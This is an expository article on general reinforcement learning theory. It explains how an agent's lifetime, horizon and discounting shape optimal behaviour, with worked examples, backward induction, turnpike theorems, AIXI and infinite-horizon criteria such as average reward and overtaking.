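# Finite and infinite interaction between an agent and its environment: how lifetime and discounting shape optimal behaviour

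## How an agent's interaction with its environment is modelled

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and the response includes a number, the reward, that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

To model an agent that seeks reward over time, we must specify how long the interaction lasts and how much a delayed reward counts. Either choice can change which action is best. An agent with one step left should take whatever reward is within reach, while an agent with a thousand steps left may do better to spend the first fifty finding out where the large rewards are. If the long-lived agent gives almost no weight to rewards beyond the next step, it will act much as if it had only one step left.

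General reinforcement learning, which Marcus Hutter, Tor Lattimore, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and others have developed since 2000, is the broadest theory in which to study these choices. It assumes very little about the environment. What happens next may depend on everything that has happened before, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo.

### One time step

Time is divided into steps, which Hutter calls cycles. In step t the agent picks an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Then step t+1 begins. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data sent over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some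 goal. As Leike points out, the robot's electronics already run at discrete frequencies, so dividing its operation into steps is less artificial than it looks.

The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, written a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given any history. It is deterministic if it always assigns probability 1 to a single action. Similarly, an environment assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of any history. This is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept, each given everything that came before it.

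This simplified model assumes that the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, which helps guarantee that an optimal policy exists. It also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike acknowledges that this second assumption fits a chess-playing program but often fails for agents in the real world, whose hardware is part of the world they act on. The assumption is especially hard to reconcile with death, because an agent outside the environment has no body for the environment to destroy.

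Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any other bounded range would do nearly as well, because multiplying all rewards by a positive factor, or adding the same constant to each, normally leaves the best policy unchanged. If rewards are unbounded, their sum can diverge, and the best policy may then no longer be clearly defined.

The value of a policy is the weighted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect if it follows the policy from now on. Write γₖ for the weight on the reward of step k. After a given history, the value at step t is the expectation of

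(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …) ÷ (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …)

Dividing by the remaining weight keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a value of 1 means full reward at every remaining step with nonzero weight. The list of weights is called the discount function. A fixed lifetime is the special case in which every step up to the last has the same weight and every later step has weight zero. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from this case and simply adds up the rewards from the current step to step m, where m is the agent's lifetime.

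An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value after every history. For example, suppose an agent faces two closed boxes, one of which holds a prize worth a reward of 1. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the agent may open only one. It can also peek, which uses up a step and brings no reward but reveals where the prize is. If two steps remain and rewards simply add up, peeking is worth 1, because the agent can then open the right box. Opening a box blind is worth ½, so the agent should peek. If only one step remains, peeking is worth 0 and opening a box blind is still worth ½, so the agent should open a box. The optimal action therefore depends on how many steps count, even when the boxes and probabilities stay the same.

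The agent picks its second action after seeing the first percept, so the calculation finds the best second action for each possible percept and then averages the resulting values over the percepts. An agent that had to commit to both actions in advance would gain nothing from peeking, since "peek, then open the left box" is worth only ½.

### Markov decision processes and general environments

Most of the literature on reinforcement learning makes the much stronger assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, illustrate this with an office robot that fetches mail. The state consists of the robot's location, whether mail is waiting and whether the robot is already carrying some. How the robot reached that state does not affect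 what happens next. An agent that can see the state can therefore ignore its history and choose its action using only the current state and the number of the current step.

Whether a problem is an MDP depends partly on how we describe it. A single frame of a video game doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but according to Leike, most Atari 2600 games become MDPs when the last four frames are treated as one percept. Combining percepts this way always works when the model depends only on a fixed length of the past, though it makes the set of states larger.

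In a general environment, the next percept may depend on the entire history. Treating the whole history as the state helps little because, as Hutter notes, a history never repeats, so each state occurs at most once in the agent's life. Learning methods for MDPs typically rely on returning to the same states many times. Hutter gives the example of an agent that lives for about 2³² steps (some four billion) and faces 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept, so it can try only a tiny fraction of them.

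General environments can also contain traps, situations from which no later action recovers the lost reward. Work on MDPs commonly rules out traps by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. This assumption is false for a robot that can drive off a cliff. The amount of reward lost to a trap depends on how many steps the agent had left.

### AIXI and the setting it leaves open

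The agent in the boxes example knew the odds, but real agents usually don't know what kind of environment they are in. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) proposed an idealised agent, now known as AIXI, that considers every environment a computer program could generate. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. The agent uses the weighted mixture of all these environments, written ξ, in place of the unknown true environment. Programs drop out of the mixture when they would have produced percepts different from those the agent has received. ξ is a semimeasure, meaning that its probabilities may sum to less than 1, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses interpreting the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies.

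To choose an action, AIXI does what the agent with the boxes did, for every remaining step. It takes the action at step t that achieves the maximum of

max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ

Each "max" runs over the actions available at one step and each "Σ" over the percepts that might follow, in the order in which they would happen. The symbol ξ is the probability that the mixture gives to those percepts, given the history and the actions. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so nobody can build AIXI, but researchers still use it as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, at the far end of its scale of machine intelligence. The formula also contains m, the last step whose reward counts, but the definition does not specify what m should be.

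In 2000 Hutter called the choice of lifespan, or of a horizon that varies from step to step, the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model, and in 2003 he repeated the phrase about the horizon. He thought other choices, such as the programming language used to measure program length, mattered only slightly.

The horizon has turned out not to be the only significant arbitrary choice, since the programming language is another. The language determines how much weight each environment gets at the start, and Leike showed that an unlucky or malicious choice makes AIXI misbehave drastically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that with bad starting weights, AIXI may never come to act optimally. In recent definitions, the user still has to supply the horizon. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the formula with both a lifetime m and a discount factor γ. *A Model-Free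 Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses an infinite sum in which each reward's weight is a fixed fraction γ of the previous one's, and leaves γ free.

### Lifetime, horizon and planning depth

Suppose a chess program searches ten moves ahead. Nobody knows at the start whether the game will last thirty moves or a hundred and thirty, and a win has the same value whenever it comes. Three lengths are easy to confuse here: how far ahead the program searches, how long the game lasts, and how far into the future rewards still count.

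- The lifetime is the number of steps the interaction actually lasts. Here it is the length of the game, which the program doesn't know.
- The horizon is how far into the future rewards count in the agent's objective. Here it reaches to the end of the game, however late that is.
- The planning depth is how many steps ahead the agent actually computes. Here it is ten moves.

The program's planning depth is shorter than its horizon, so it uses an estimate for the moves it can't search. When the search reaches its tenth move, the program scores the resulting positions by how promising they look and uses that score in place of the rest of the game. A faster computer would let it search deeper and rely less on the estimate. But if the program's *horizon* were ten moves, no amount of computing power would help, because it would give no weight to a forced win on move eleven even if its search found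 one.

Hutter gives the example of an agent that plays one chess game after another, with a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. An agent that maximises all its future rewards tries to win as many games as it can, as fast as it can. An agent whose horizon is much longer than a typical game performs just as well. An agent that looks only at the next reward plays terribly, even if the reward also depends on the pieces on the board.

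Researchers have used "horizon" for all three lengths, which can confuse readers who compare papers. Boutilier and colleagues use it for the number of steps a course of action will run, which is close to the lifetime. Hutter uses it for the number of future rewards the agent counts in the total it maximises at a given step. If the agent counts every reward up to a known last step m, this horizon equals its remaining lifetime and shrinks by one each step. If the agent always counts the next h rewards, the horizon stays at length h and its end moves one step later each time.

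Papers on practical planning methods often use "horizon" to mean the depth of the search. In *HaM-World* (2026), the "planning horizon" is six because the planner uses its model of the world to choose a sequence of six actions. It then plans again from a new observation at the next step, and the task itself lasts longer than six steps. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) avoids this ambiguity by using "planning window" for algorithms that consider action sequences ending before the process does.

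*POMRL* (2022) uses one discount factor to judge the agent's results and a smaller one to guide its planning.

A finite planning depth can also be used deliberately to approximate an infinite horizon. Kim and Lee observe that computing their full sum of rewards would take an infinitely long run, whereas a sum cut off after H steps takes only H steps. Because distant rewards have little weight in their set-up, a large enough H brings the two sums arbitrarily close. The agent's objective still extends over an infinite horizon, even though the calculation is finite.

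### A finite life of unknown length

Hutter says that an agent's lifetime is in practice "always large but finite", and that it is usually not known in advance because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how good its outputs are. Boutilier and colleagues describe a similar situation, the "indefinite-horizon" problem, in which an agent works towards a goal and stops when it reaches it. The number of steps is finite, but nobody can determine it in advance.

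Much of the theory assumes an interaction that never ends. Leike takes the last step to be at infinity when the notation for a value does not specify one, and Kim and Lee define the possible outcomes as infinite sequences of actions and percepts. This assumption is attractive because it avoids a special final step and the need to justify a particular value of m. In 2000 Hutter wrote that he would ideally set m to infinity, but that several subtleties prevented him from simply doing so. In 2003 he assumed a finite horizon for most of his treatment to avoid "various technical and philosophical problems".

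The theory therefore has two convenient cases, one in which the agent knows which step will be its last and one in which there is no last step. Real agents fit neither. Hutter was unsure how much this mismatch matters for what an agent should do. He thought the choice of horizon might hardly matter as long as the number of steps is enormous and simple to describe, such as 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or it might turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

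## Acting with a known last step

An agent that knows which step will be its last can plan backwards from it. Nothing it does at the last step affects any later reward, so it should take the action with the highest expected immediate reward. Learning something new at that point is useless, and so is a good reputation in the last round of a repeated game. Once the agent knows what the last step is worth in every situation, it can solve the step before by adding each action's immediate reward to the value of the situation that follows. It then repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the present.

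This method is known as backward induction. In an MDP, let Vₙ(s) be the highest total reward that the agent can expect from state s with n steps left. V₀(s) is 0 for every state, and for larger n

Vₙ(s) = max [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′) ]

The "max" runs over the available actions a and the "Σ" over the possible next states s′. The term r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. To find its best action with n steps left, the agent needs only the values for n − 1 steps, so it never has to list whole plans. For general environments, Hutter uses the same recursion but replaces the state with the complete history.

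The best action in a state can change as time runs out. Boutilier and colleagues show this with their office robot, which now has to deliver coffee as well as mail. The robot earns 1 for every step on which no mail is waiting and 3 for every step on which the user isn't waiting for coffee. Picking up either item takes one step and always works. Delivering mail always works too, but each attempt to deliver coffee succeeds only 30% of the time.

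Suppose the user is waiting for both coffee and mail, and the robot is empty-handed. The robot's best action in this state depends on how many steps are left. With two steps left, it should pick up the mail, because delivering it earns a certain reward of 1, while one attempt at the coffee has an expected reward of only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With three steps left, it should try to get the coffee. It has time for two attempts, and if the first succeeds, it earns the reward of 3 twice. The expected reward is 2.43 for the coffee and only 2 for the mail.

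A policy for a finite life must specify what to do for every combination of state and number of steps left. Boutilier and colleagues explain that this is unnecessary when the interaction never ends and the agent discounts its rewards. Infinitely many steps always remain, so at least one optimal policy depends on the state alone.

### Building before harvesting

In the next example, the agent has two actions. It can build, which earns nothing but raises its yield by 1, or it can harvest, which earns a reward equal to the current yield. The yield starts at 2. (Dividing all these rewards by the same large number would bring them back into the usual range.)

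Building should always come first. If a plan contains a harvest followed immediately by a build, swapping the two makes that harvest worth 1 more and changes nothing else. The agent therefore only has to decide how many times to build. If it builds b times in a life of n steps, it harvests n − b times at a yield of 2 + b, for a total of

(2 + b) × (n − b)

With n steps, the number of harvests and the yield per harvest always add up to n + 2, so their product is largest when they are as close to equal as possible. With ten steps, the agent should build 4 times and then harvest 6 times at a yield of 6, for a total of 36. Harvesting from the start would earn only 20. With twenty steps, it should build 9 times and then harvest 11 times at a yield of 11, for a total of 121.

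Backward induction finds the same plans without the formula. With n steps left and a yield of y, harvesting is worth y + Vₙ₋₁(y) and building is worth Vₙ₋₁(y + 1). The table lists the larger of these two values, starting from the last step.

| Steps left | Yield 2 | Yield 3 | Yield 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (harvest) | 3 (harvest) | 4 (harvest) |
| 2 | 4 (harvest) | 6 (harvest) | 8 (harvest) |
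| 3 | 6 (either) | 9 (harvest) | 12 (harvest) |
| 4 | 9 (build) | 12 (either) | 16 (harvest) |
| 5 | 12 (build) | 16 (build) | 20 (either) |

When n steps remain, an agent that builds gives up one harvest at the current yield, y, and adds 1 to each of the n − 1 harvests that could follow. Building is therefore worthwhile if n − 1 is greater than y. Backward induction solves the ten-step problem with 55 of these comparisons, whereas an exhaustive search would evaluate all 1,024 sequences of ten actions.

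The agent with ten steps and the agent with twenty behave identically for the first four steps. At the fifth step, both have a yield of 6, but the ten-step agent starts harvesting while the twenty-step agent keeps building, because it has fifteen steps left after this one, compared with five.

### When the last step stops mattering

A distant end often makes no difference to what an agent should do now. Suppose an agent must choose between a single reward of 1 now and a reward of 0.1 at every step from now on, and that each reward counts for 91% as much as the same reward one step earlier. If the interaction never ends, the stream of rewards is worth 0.1 ÷ 0.09, or about 1.11, so the agent should choose the stream. If the interaction lasts 24 steps or fewer, the stream is worth less than 1, and the agent should take the single reward. If it lasts 25 steps or more, the stream is worth more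 than 1, and the agent should choose it however long the interaction lasts.

Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved a similar result for every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions. If the lifetime is long enough, the best first action is one that would also be optimal over an infinite horizon. Shapiro also gave an upper bound on the lifetime needed. Such results are called turnpike theorems. According to *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012), the name comes from the resemblance to a highway map with entrance and exit ramps. The best route joins the highway, stays on it for most of the journey and leaves it near the destination.

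Piunovskiy (2021) gives a short proof in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*. Let Δ be the smallest gap in infinite-horizon value between a suboptimal action and the best action in the same state. Δ is greater than zero because there are finitely many states and actions. As n grows, the n-step values converge to the infinite-horizon values. Once every n-step value is less than Δ/2 from its limit, the errors are too small to make a suboptimal action look best.

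There is therefore a number K* such that an agent with T steps to live can spend the first T − K* steps acting as if it will live forever. It needs to take the end into account only in the last K* steps. This remains true if the agent gets a bonus that depends on its final state. For the same reason, a planner that searches deep enough in a discounted MDP will choose a good first action even if it estimates the value of the final states badly.

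K* can be large when two actions are nearly tied. In the example above, if each reward counts for 91% of the one before, the stream must last 25 steps to be worth more than the single reward. At 90.1% it must last 45 steps, and at 90.01%, 66. At exactly 90% the two options are equally good over an infinite horizon, but an agent with any finite lifetime should take the single reward. Piunovskiy warns that in such ties, an action that is optimal for an infinite lifetime may be wrong for every finite one.

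*Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for all but some exceptional finite MDPs, the number of steps an agent must plan ahead grows without bound as the discount factor approaches certain values. Practitioners who estimate a discount factor and use it to decide how far ahead to plan could therefore reach a very different answer because of a small error in the estimate.

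Without discounting, the total reward usually keeps growing with n, so the proof above fails. Piunovskiy proves a replacement result under the extra condition that, as n grows, the value of one additional step of life approaches the same amount from every state. Under this condition, the best decisions early in a long life also achieve the highest possible average reward.

The building example satisfies this condition if we cap the yield at, say, 5. With six or more steps left, the agent should build if its yield is below 5 and harvest otherwise. In a life of 1,000 steps, it builds 3 times and harvests 997 times. Without the cap, it builds 499 times and harvests 501 times. The first action is still the same for every lifetime of four steps or more, but the agent switches to harvesting later as the lifetime grows. The theorem doesn't cover the uncapped version because the yield can take infinitely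 many values.

Even a small finite MDP can violate the condition. Suppose the agent must choose one of two machines at the start and can't switch afterwards. Machine A gives a reward of 1 at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. Machine B gives ½ at step 1 and then 1 at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on. A is better by ½ if the lifetime is an even number of steps, and B is better by ½ if it is odd. Even an agent with about a million steps to live would need to know whether the exact number is even or odd. With any discounting, B is better for all sufficiently long lifetimes.

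In a series of separate chess games, the best move depends only on the rest of the current game, so the end of the agent's life is irrelevant if it comes after that game. Hutter shows that when an environment splits into independent episodes of at most l steps, every horizon of l steps or more leads to the same action. He suggests that this may extend to environments whose parts are loosely connected, but he doesn't prove it.

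Turnpike results are also useful when the last step is unknown. Backward induction can start from the upper limit of a random lifetime, but it has no starting point if there is no such limit. For that case, *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (1996) finds a turnpike horizon and then solves the problem over that many steps. The agent follows a rolling plan, recalculating it as it goes.

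### Training under a time limit

Researchers commonly train reinforcement learning agents in episodes that end after a fixed number of steps. The agent often can't tell which step will be the last, because its observations don't include the time. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that this can lead to poor policies and unstable training, and they argued that the right remedy depends on why the limit is there.

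Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible before time runs out. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent's input should then include the time remaining. For example, when the office robot is empty-handed, it should pick up the mail with two steps left and the coffee with three. Without the time remaining as input, these two situations look identical to the robot, so it can't learn to treat them differently.

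In other cases, the time limit is only a convenience. Researchers may restart a walking robot every thousand steps so that it experiences a greater variety of situations, even though they want it to walk indefinitely. It would be a mistake to treat this cut-off as the end of all reward. Many learning methods estimate the value of a state by adding the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the next state. The next state is worth nothing if the robot has fallen and can't get up, but if the episode has only reached its time limit, the learner should still use its estimate for the state the robot was in when the episode stopped.

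Treating a time limit as a real ending can cause a large error in the learner's value estimates. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, its situation always looks the same, and each reward counts for 99% of the one before. The true value is 100. If episodes last 100 steps and the learner treats every cut-off as a real ending, its estimate will settle at about 50. Pardo and colleagues found that handling time limits correctly improved the performance and stability of existing algorithms on several control tasks.

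OpenAI's Gym, a widely used library of training environments, originally marked the end of an episode with a single flag, "done". Since 2022, Gym and its successor, Gymnasium, have used two. "Terminated" means the task itself has ended, for instance because a robot has fallen over, and "truncated" means something outside the task has cut the episode short. The learner should value the future at zero after a termination and use its own estimate after a truncation. According to Gymnasium's documentation, a time limit that belongs to the task counts as a termination, and the agent's observations must then include the remaining time.

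### Arguments for and against a fixed lifetime

If the last step m is known and people care about the total reward up to that step, maximising that total is the correct objective. Discounting would make the agent undervalue late rewards for no reason.

A fixed lifetime also lets the agent keep its plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that this is because the weight of a given step is the same whenever the agent makes its calculation. In the building example, an agent with ten steps plans at step 1 to start harvesting at step 5. At step 5, it has a yield of 6 and six steps left, and harvesting is still the best choice when it recalculates. An agent that always counted the *next* ten steps would still have ten steps to plan for at step 5, so it would abandon its plan and keep building.

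For a task that really does have a fixed length, such as a competition with a set number of rounds, these arguments seem decisive.

Most tasks have no such fixed length, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce the total reward. In the building example, an agent that expects twenty steps but gets only ten will build 9 times and harvest once, for a total of 11 instead of 36. The opposite mistake does less harm. An agent that expects ten steps earns 36 in that time. If it then learns that it has ten more, it can build twice and harvest 8 times at a yield of 8, for a total of 100 instead of 121.

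The lifetime may also depend on what the agent does, because people tend to run a system for longer if it performs well. An agent that spends its first nine steps building has no results yet, and its operators may switch it off before the harvest. If m depends partly on the agent's policy in this way, the agent can't treat it as a fixed number when choosing that policy.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers it a more serious problem that a plain total does not depend on whether rewards come early or late. In his example, an agent receives only one reward in its life, when it first takes a certain action. If it does so at step k, the reward is (k − 1)/k, so the agent should always wait until its last step. With a lifetime of 10 it receives 0.9 at step 10, and with a lifetime of 1,000 it receives 0.999 at step 1,000. Most people would rather have the 0.9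 at step 10 than wait another 990 steps for an extra 0.099, so they would not want the agent to maximise the plain total, even when they know its lifetime m exactly.

Finally, Lattimore and Hutter object that a fixed lifetime makes asymptotic analysis impossible. Much of the theory of learning agents concerns whether an agent's value approaches the best possible value over time, which is a meaningless question for an agent that stops at step m. Researchers can instead study a series of agents with longer and longer lifetimes, but each has a different objective, and their policies need not converge. Given the two machines described above, the agents in such a series would alternate between A and B forever.

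## Acting forever with no discounting

If the interaction never ends, nobody has to guess m, and no agent runs out of time halfway through a plan. Researchers can also study how well an agent does in the long run. Hutter would like a learning agent to eventually perform as well as one that knew the environment from the start, but an agent that stops at step m may never get that far. An endless future also makes exploration easy to justify, because a finite number of steps used for learning can improve results at infinitely many later ones. In 2000 Hutter wrote that a large enough horizon, or a general enough set of starting beliefs, would remove most of the difficulty of deciding when to explore.

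If we define such an agent by summing its rewards over a lifetime m and letting m grow without limit, the total may become infinite. Even when the total stays finite, the agent may put off its reward forever.

### Infinite totals

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and another earns 1 at every second step. After 1,000 steps, the totals are 1,000 and 500. Over an endless life both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't favour the first policy. A policy that earns 1 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on also has an infinite total, although it collects just 20 rewards in its first million steps. Dividing by the remaining weight, as in the definition of value, doesn't help, because the remaining weight is also infinite when every step has weight 1.

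The problem is worse for an agent that doesn't know its environment. AIXI assigns some weight to an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does. This environment alone makes the expected total reward infinite for every policy, so AIXI would have no basis for choosing between actions.

Excluding environments that give reward forever wouldn't be enough. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers agents that, like AIXI, give some probability to every computable environment. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each infinite sequence of percepts. De Blanc proved that if a program can find sequences with arbitrarily high utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

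The proof constructs a series of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. This is possible because short programs can produce enormous numbers. For infinitely many of these environments, the utility is at least 1 divided by the probability, so each adds at least 1 to the expected utility and the sum diverges. These environments can all stop giving rewards after a finite time, so the total reward in each can be finite.

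### The agent that never stops

Hutter's postponement example doesn't involve infinite totals. The agent can take an action we'll call stopping, and its only reward is the (k − 1)/k it gets for stopping at step k. Because this reward grows with k, an agent with a lifetime of m steps should wait until step m to stop. At any given step, then, every optimal agent with a longer lifetime waits. If we let m grow without limit and copy what these agents do at each step, we get an agent that always waits and so gets no reward. Yet, as Hutter points out, it could have had a reward as close to 1 as we like by stopping late enough. Stopping at step 100, for example, gives 0.99.

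A limit of optimal policies is therefore not always optimal. As m grows, the optimal policies agree with "never stop" for more and more steps, and their values approach 1, but the value of never stopping is 0. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) discusses such cases under the name "discontinuity at infinity". The turnpike theorems for finite MDPs don't rule this case out, because the reward for stopping is different at every step, so an MDP for this example needs infinitely many states.

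No policy in this example is optimal, because whichever step the agent stops at, stopping one step later gives a slightly larger reward. Near-optimal policies are easy to find, since stopping at any step from 1/ε onwards gives a reward within ε of 1. A discounting agent also stops eventually, but an agent with a moving horizon of two or more steps waits forever.

Hutter gives another example in which the agent can earn many rewards. After working for s days in a row, it can take s² days of holiday. It earns 1 on each day of holiday and nothing on a working day. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off. Alternating between 2 days of work and 4 days of holiday would earn only 72. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before its holiday, and in the limit it works every day and so earns nothing.

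### Ever-better wine and Satan's apple

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when we should drink a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever, a puzzle reproduced in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Waiting one more day is always better, but never drinking the wine is worst. If there is a limit to how good the wine can get, we can drink it when it is nearly that good. If there is no limit, every day we could choose is far worse than some later day.

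Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, make the same distinction for a person who can choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life approaches an upper limit, they suggest choosing a very large number of years. If the value grows without limit, they think we can only rank the choices, so that two years is better than one but no choice is the rational one.

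*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) turns this advice into a rule. If no act is best, the agent may choose any act whose expected utility is within 1/10ⁿ of the upper limit, for some large n. If there is no upper limit, it may choose any act whose expected utility is at least 10ⁿ. In Hutter's example, n = 3 would allow the agent to stop at step 1,000 or later. The rule gives a sensible result, but someone still has to choose n, and assuming an endless life was meant to avoid such arbitrary numbers.

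An agent that can change its mind may also fail to carry out a near-optimal plan. Suppose it plans to stop at step 1,000. When it gets there, stopping gives a reward of 0.999, but stopping one step later gives slightly more. If it expects to stop at step 1,001, it should wait. At step 1,001, it can postpone stopping again for the same reason.

Arntzenius and colleagues tell a story about a man in Purgatory who makes this kind of mistake. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, before he goes to Heaven, God offers him two more days there for another day in Hell. He accepts this offer and every later one, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues say he goes wrong because he judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

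Whatever rule Hutter's agent follows, it must make a mistake at some step, even if it predicts its own future choices perfectly. Suppose the agent knows at which steps it would stop if it reached them. If it would stop at step 1,000 and also at some later step, stopping at step 1,000 is a mistake, because waiting leads to a larger reward. If it would stop at step 1,000 but never afterwards, waiting at step 1,001 is a mistake, because it leads to no reward. If it would never stop, waiting is a mistake at every step after the first.

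Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a case in which an agent can choose correctly at each step and still end in disaster. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she decides on them all within an hour. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

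Taking one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. If Eve is sure that her choice about one piece won't affect her other choices, she always does better by taking that piece. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have given her 0.

Arntzenius and colleagues think what Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she should commit to taking some large but finite number of pieces. If she can't, planning to stop after a million pieces is useless, because she will have just as good a reason to take the next one. They accept that a perfectly rational Eve may then be expelled, and they attribute this to her inability to bind herself. To make this easier to believe, they imagine an infinite series of advisers in separate rooms, each advising her on one piece. An adviser who can't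 influence the others should tell Eve to take the piece.

Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and therefore faces a different problem. A theory of rational choice that leads to disaster in the original problem can't be defended by showing that it works well in another one. Meacham also considers the rule of taking the first 100 pieces and refusing the rest, which would keep Eve in the Garden with almost the whole apple. Causal decision theory evaluates acts by their expected effects, and by that standard Eve would do better following this rule than following causal decision theory.

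The dispute also affects arguments about "money pumps", in which an agent accepts a series of trades that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* argues that agents in cases like Eve's are vulnerable to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. It concludes that money pump arguments are invalid if neither binding nor any other solution works.

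The designer of an artificial agent can solve the practical problem by fixing in advance when the agent will stop. In Hutter's example, a program that stops at step 1,000 and never reconsiders will earn 0.999. An agent that recalculates the best total at every step can keep postponing the stop.

### Average reward

One way to compare policies whose total rewards are infinite is by their average reward, which is the limit of the total after n steps divided by n, as n goes to infinity. A policy that earns 1 at every step has an average reward of 1, and one that earns 1 at every second step has an average of ½. If the rewards come only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average is 0.

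Average reward also works well in the example with work and holidays. Suppose the agent works for 1 day and takes 1 off, then works for 2 and takes 4 off, then works for 3 and takes 9 off, and so on. After ten rounds, it has spent 385 of its 440 days (87.5%) on holiday. After a hundred rounds, the proportion is 98.5%. Its average reward approaches 1, the highest possible value, and the agent never has to choose a last day of work.

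However, Hutter points out that the rewards in any finite stretch of time have no effect on an infinite average. An agent that does nothing for its first million steps and then earns 1 per step forever has the same average reward as one that earns 1 per step from the start. At any point, waiting one more step doesn't lower the agent's average, provided it eventually starts earning. Because this is true at every step, the agent could keep waiting and never start. In the postponement example, a single reward averages out to 0 over infinitely many steps, so every policy has an average reward of 0 and stopping at step 100 is no better than never stopping.

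Falling into a trap can lower the average reward, because the trap can reduce the reward at every later step. But a loss that the agent can eventually make up for may leave the average unchanged, however long that takes.

The average may also fail to settle on any value. Hutter gives the example of a reward of 1 for one step, then 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on. The average falls to ⅓ at the end of each run of zeros and rises to about ⅔ at the end of each run of ones. Researchers often study MDPs in which the limit is sure to exist, but Hutter wanted a theory that covers more general environments. (When the average and the long-run discounted value do both settle, he proved, they are equal.)

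To distinguish policies with the same average reward, we can subtract that average from each reward and add up the differences. This sum is called the differential gain. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a differential gain of 0, and one that earns nothing for five steps and then 1 forever has a differential gain of −5. Hutter accepts infinite gains because they can still be ranked. But the sum may keep going up and down instead of settling, as it does for the two machines from the previous section. Both have an average reward of ½, and their running sums alternate between 0 and −½.

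### The overtaking criterion

Economists introduced the overtaking criterion in the 1960s to compare economic growth plans with no final date. We compare two policies by their running totals of reward instead of calculating one number for each. One policy overtakes the other if its lead eventually stays above some fixed positive amount.

An agent that earns 1 per step from the start overtakes one that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step after that, because the first agent's lead grows to a million and stays there. The table compares this criterion with total and average reward.

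| Policies compared | Plain total | Average reward | Overtaking criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 1 at every step, or at every second step | Both infinite | 1 and ½ | Every step is better |
| Earn 1 from the start, or after a million idle steps | Both infinite | Both 1 | From the start is better |
| Stop at step 100, or never stop | 0.99 and 0 | Both 0 | Step 100 is better |
| Stop at step 100, or at step 101 | 0.99 and 0.9901 | Both 0 | Step 101 is better |
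| Machine A, or machine B | Both infinite | Both ½ | No ranking |

The overtaking criterion can't rank machine A, whose rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, against machine B, whose rewards are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Their total rewards always differ by ½, but the machine with the higher total changes at every step. We can't call the machines equally good either, because the difference never shrinks.

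In the postponement example, the criterion ranks every policy that stops at step 2 or later above never stopping. But there is still no best policy, because stopping one step later is always better.

### Hutter's limit

Hutter proposed a way to let the lifetime go to infinity that always gives the agent an action to take. For a given history, the method finds the best next action for a lifetime of m steps, then for m + 1, m + 2 and so on. The agent has only finitely many actions, so at least one of them must be best for infinitely many of these lifetimes. The agent takes any such action. This works even when the best action keeps changing with the lifetime and when the total reward has no limit.

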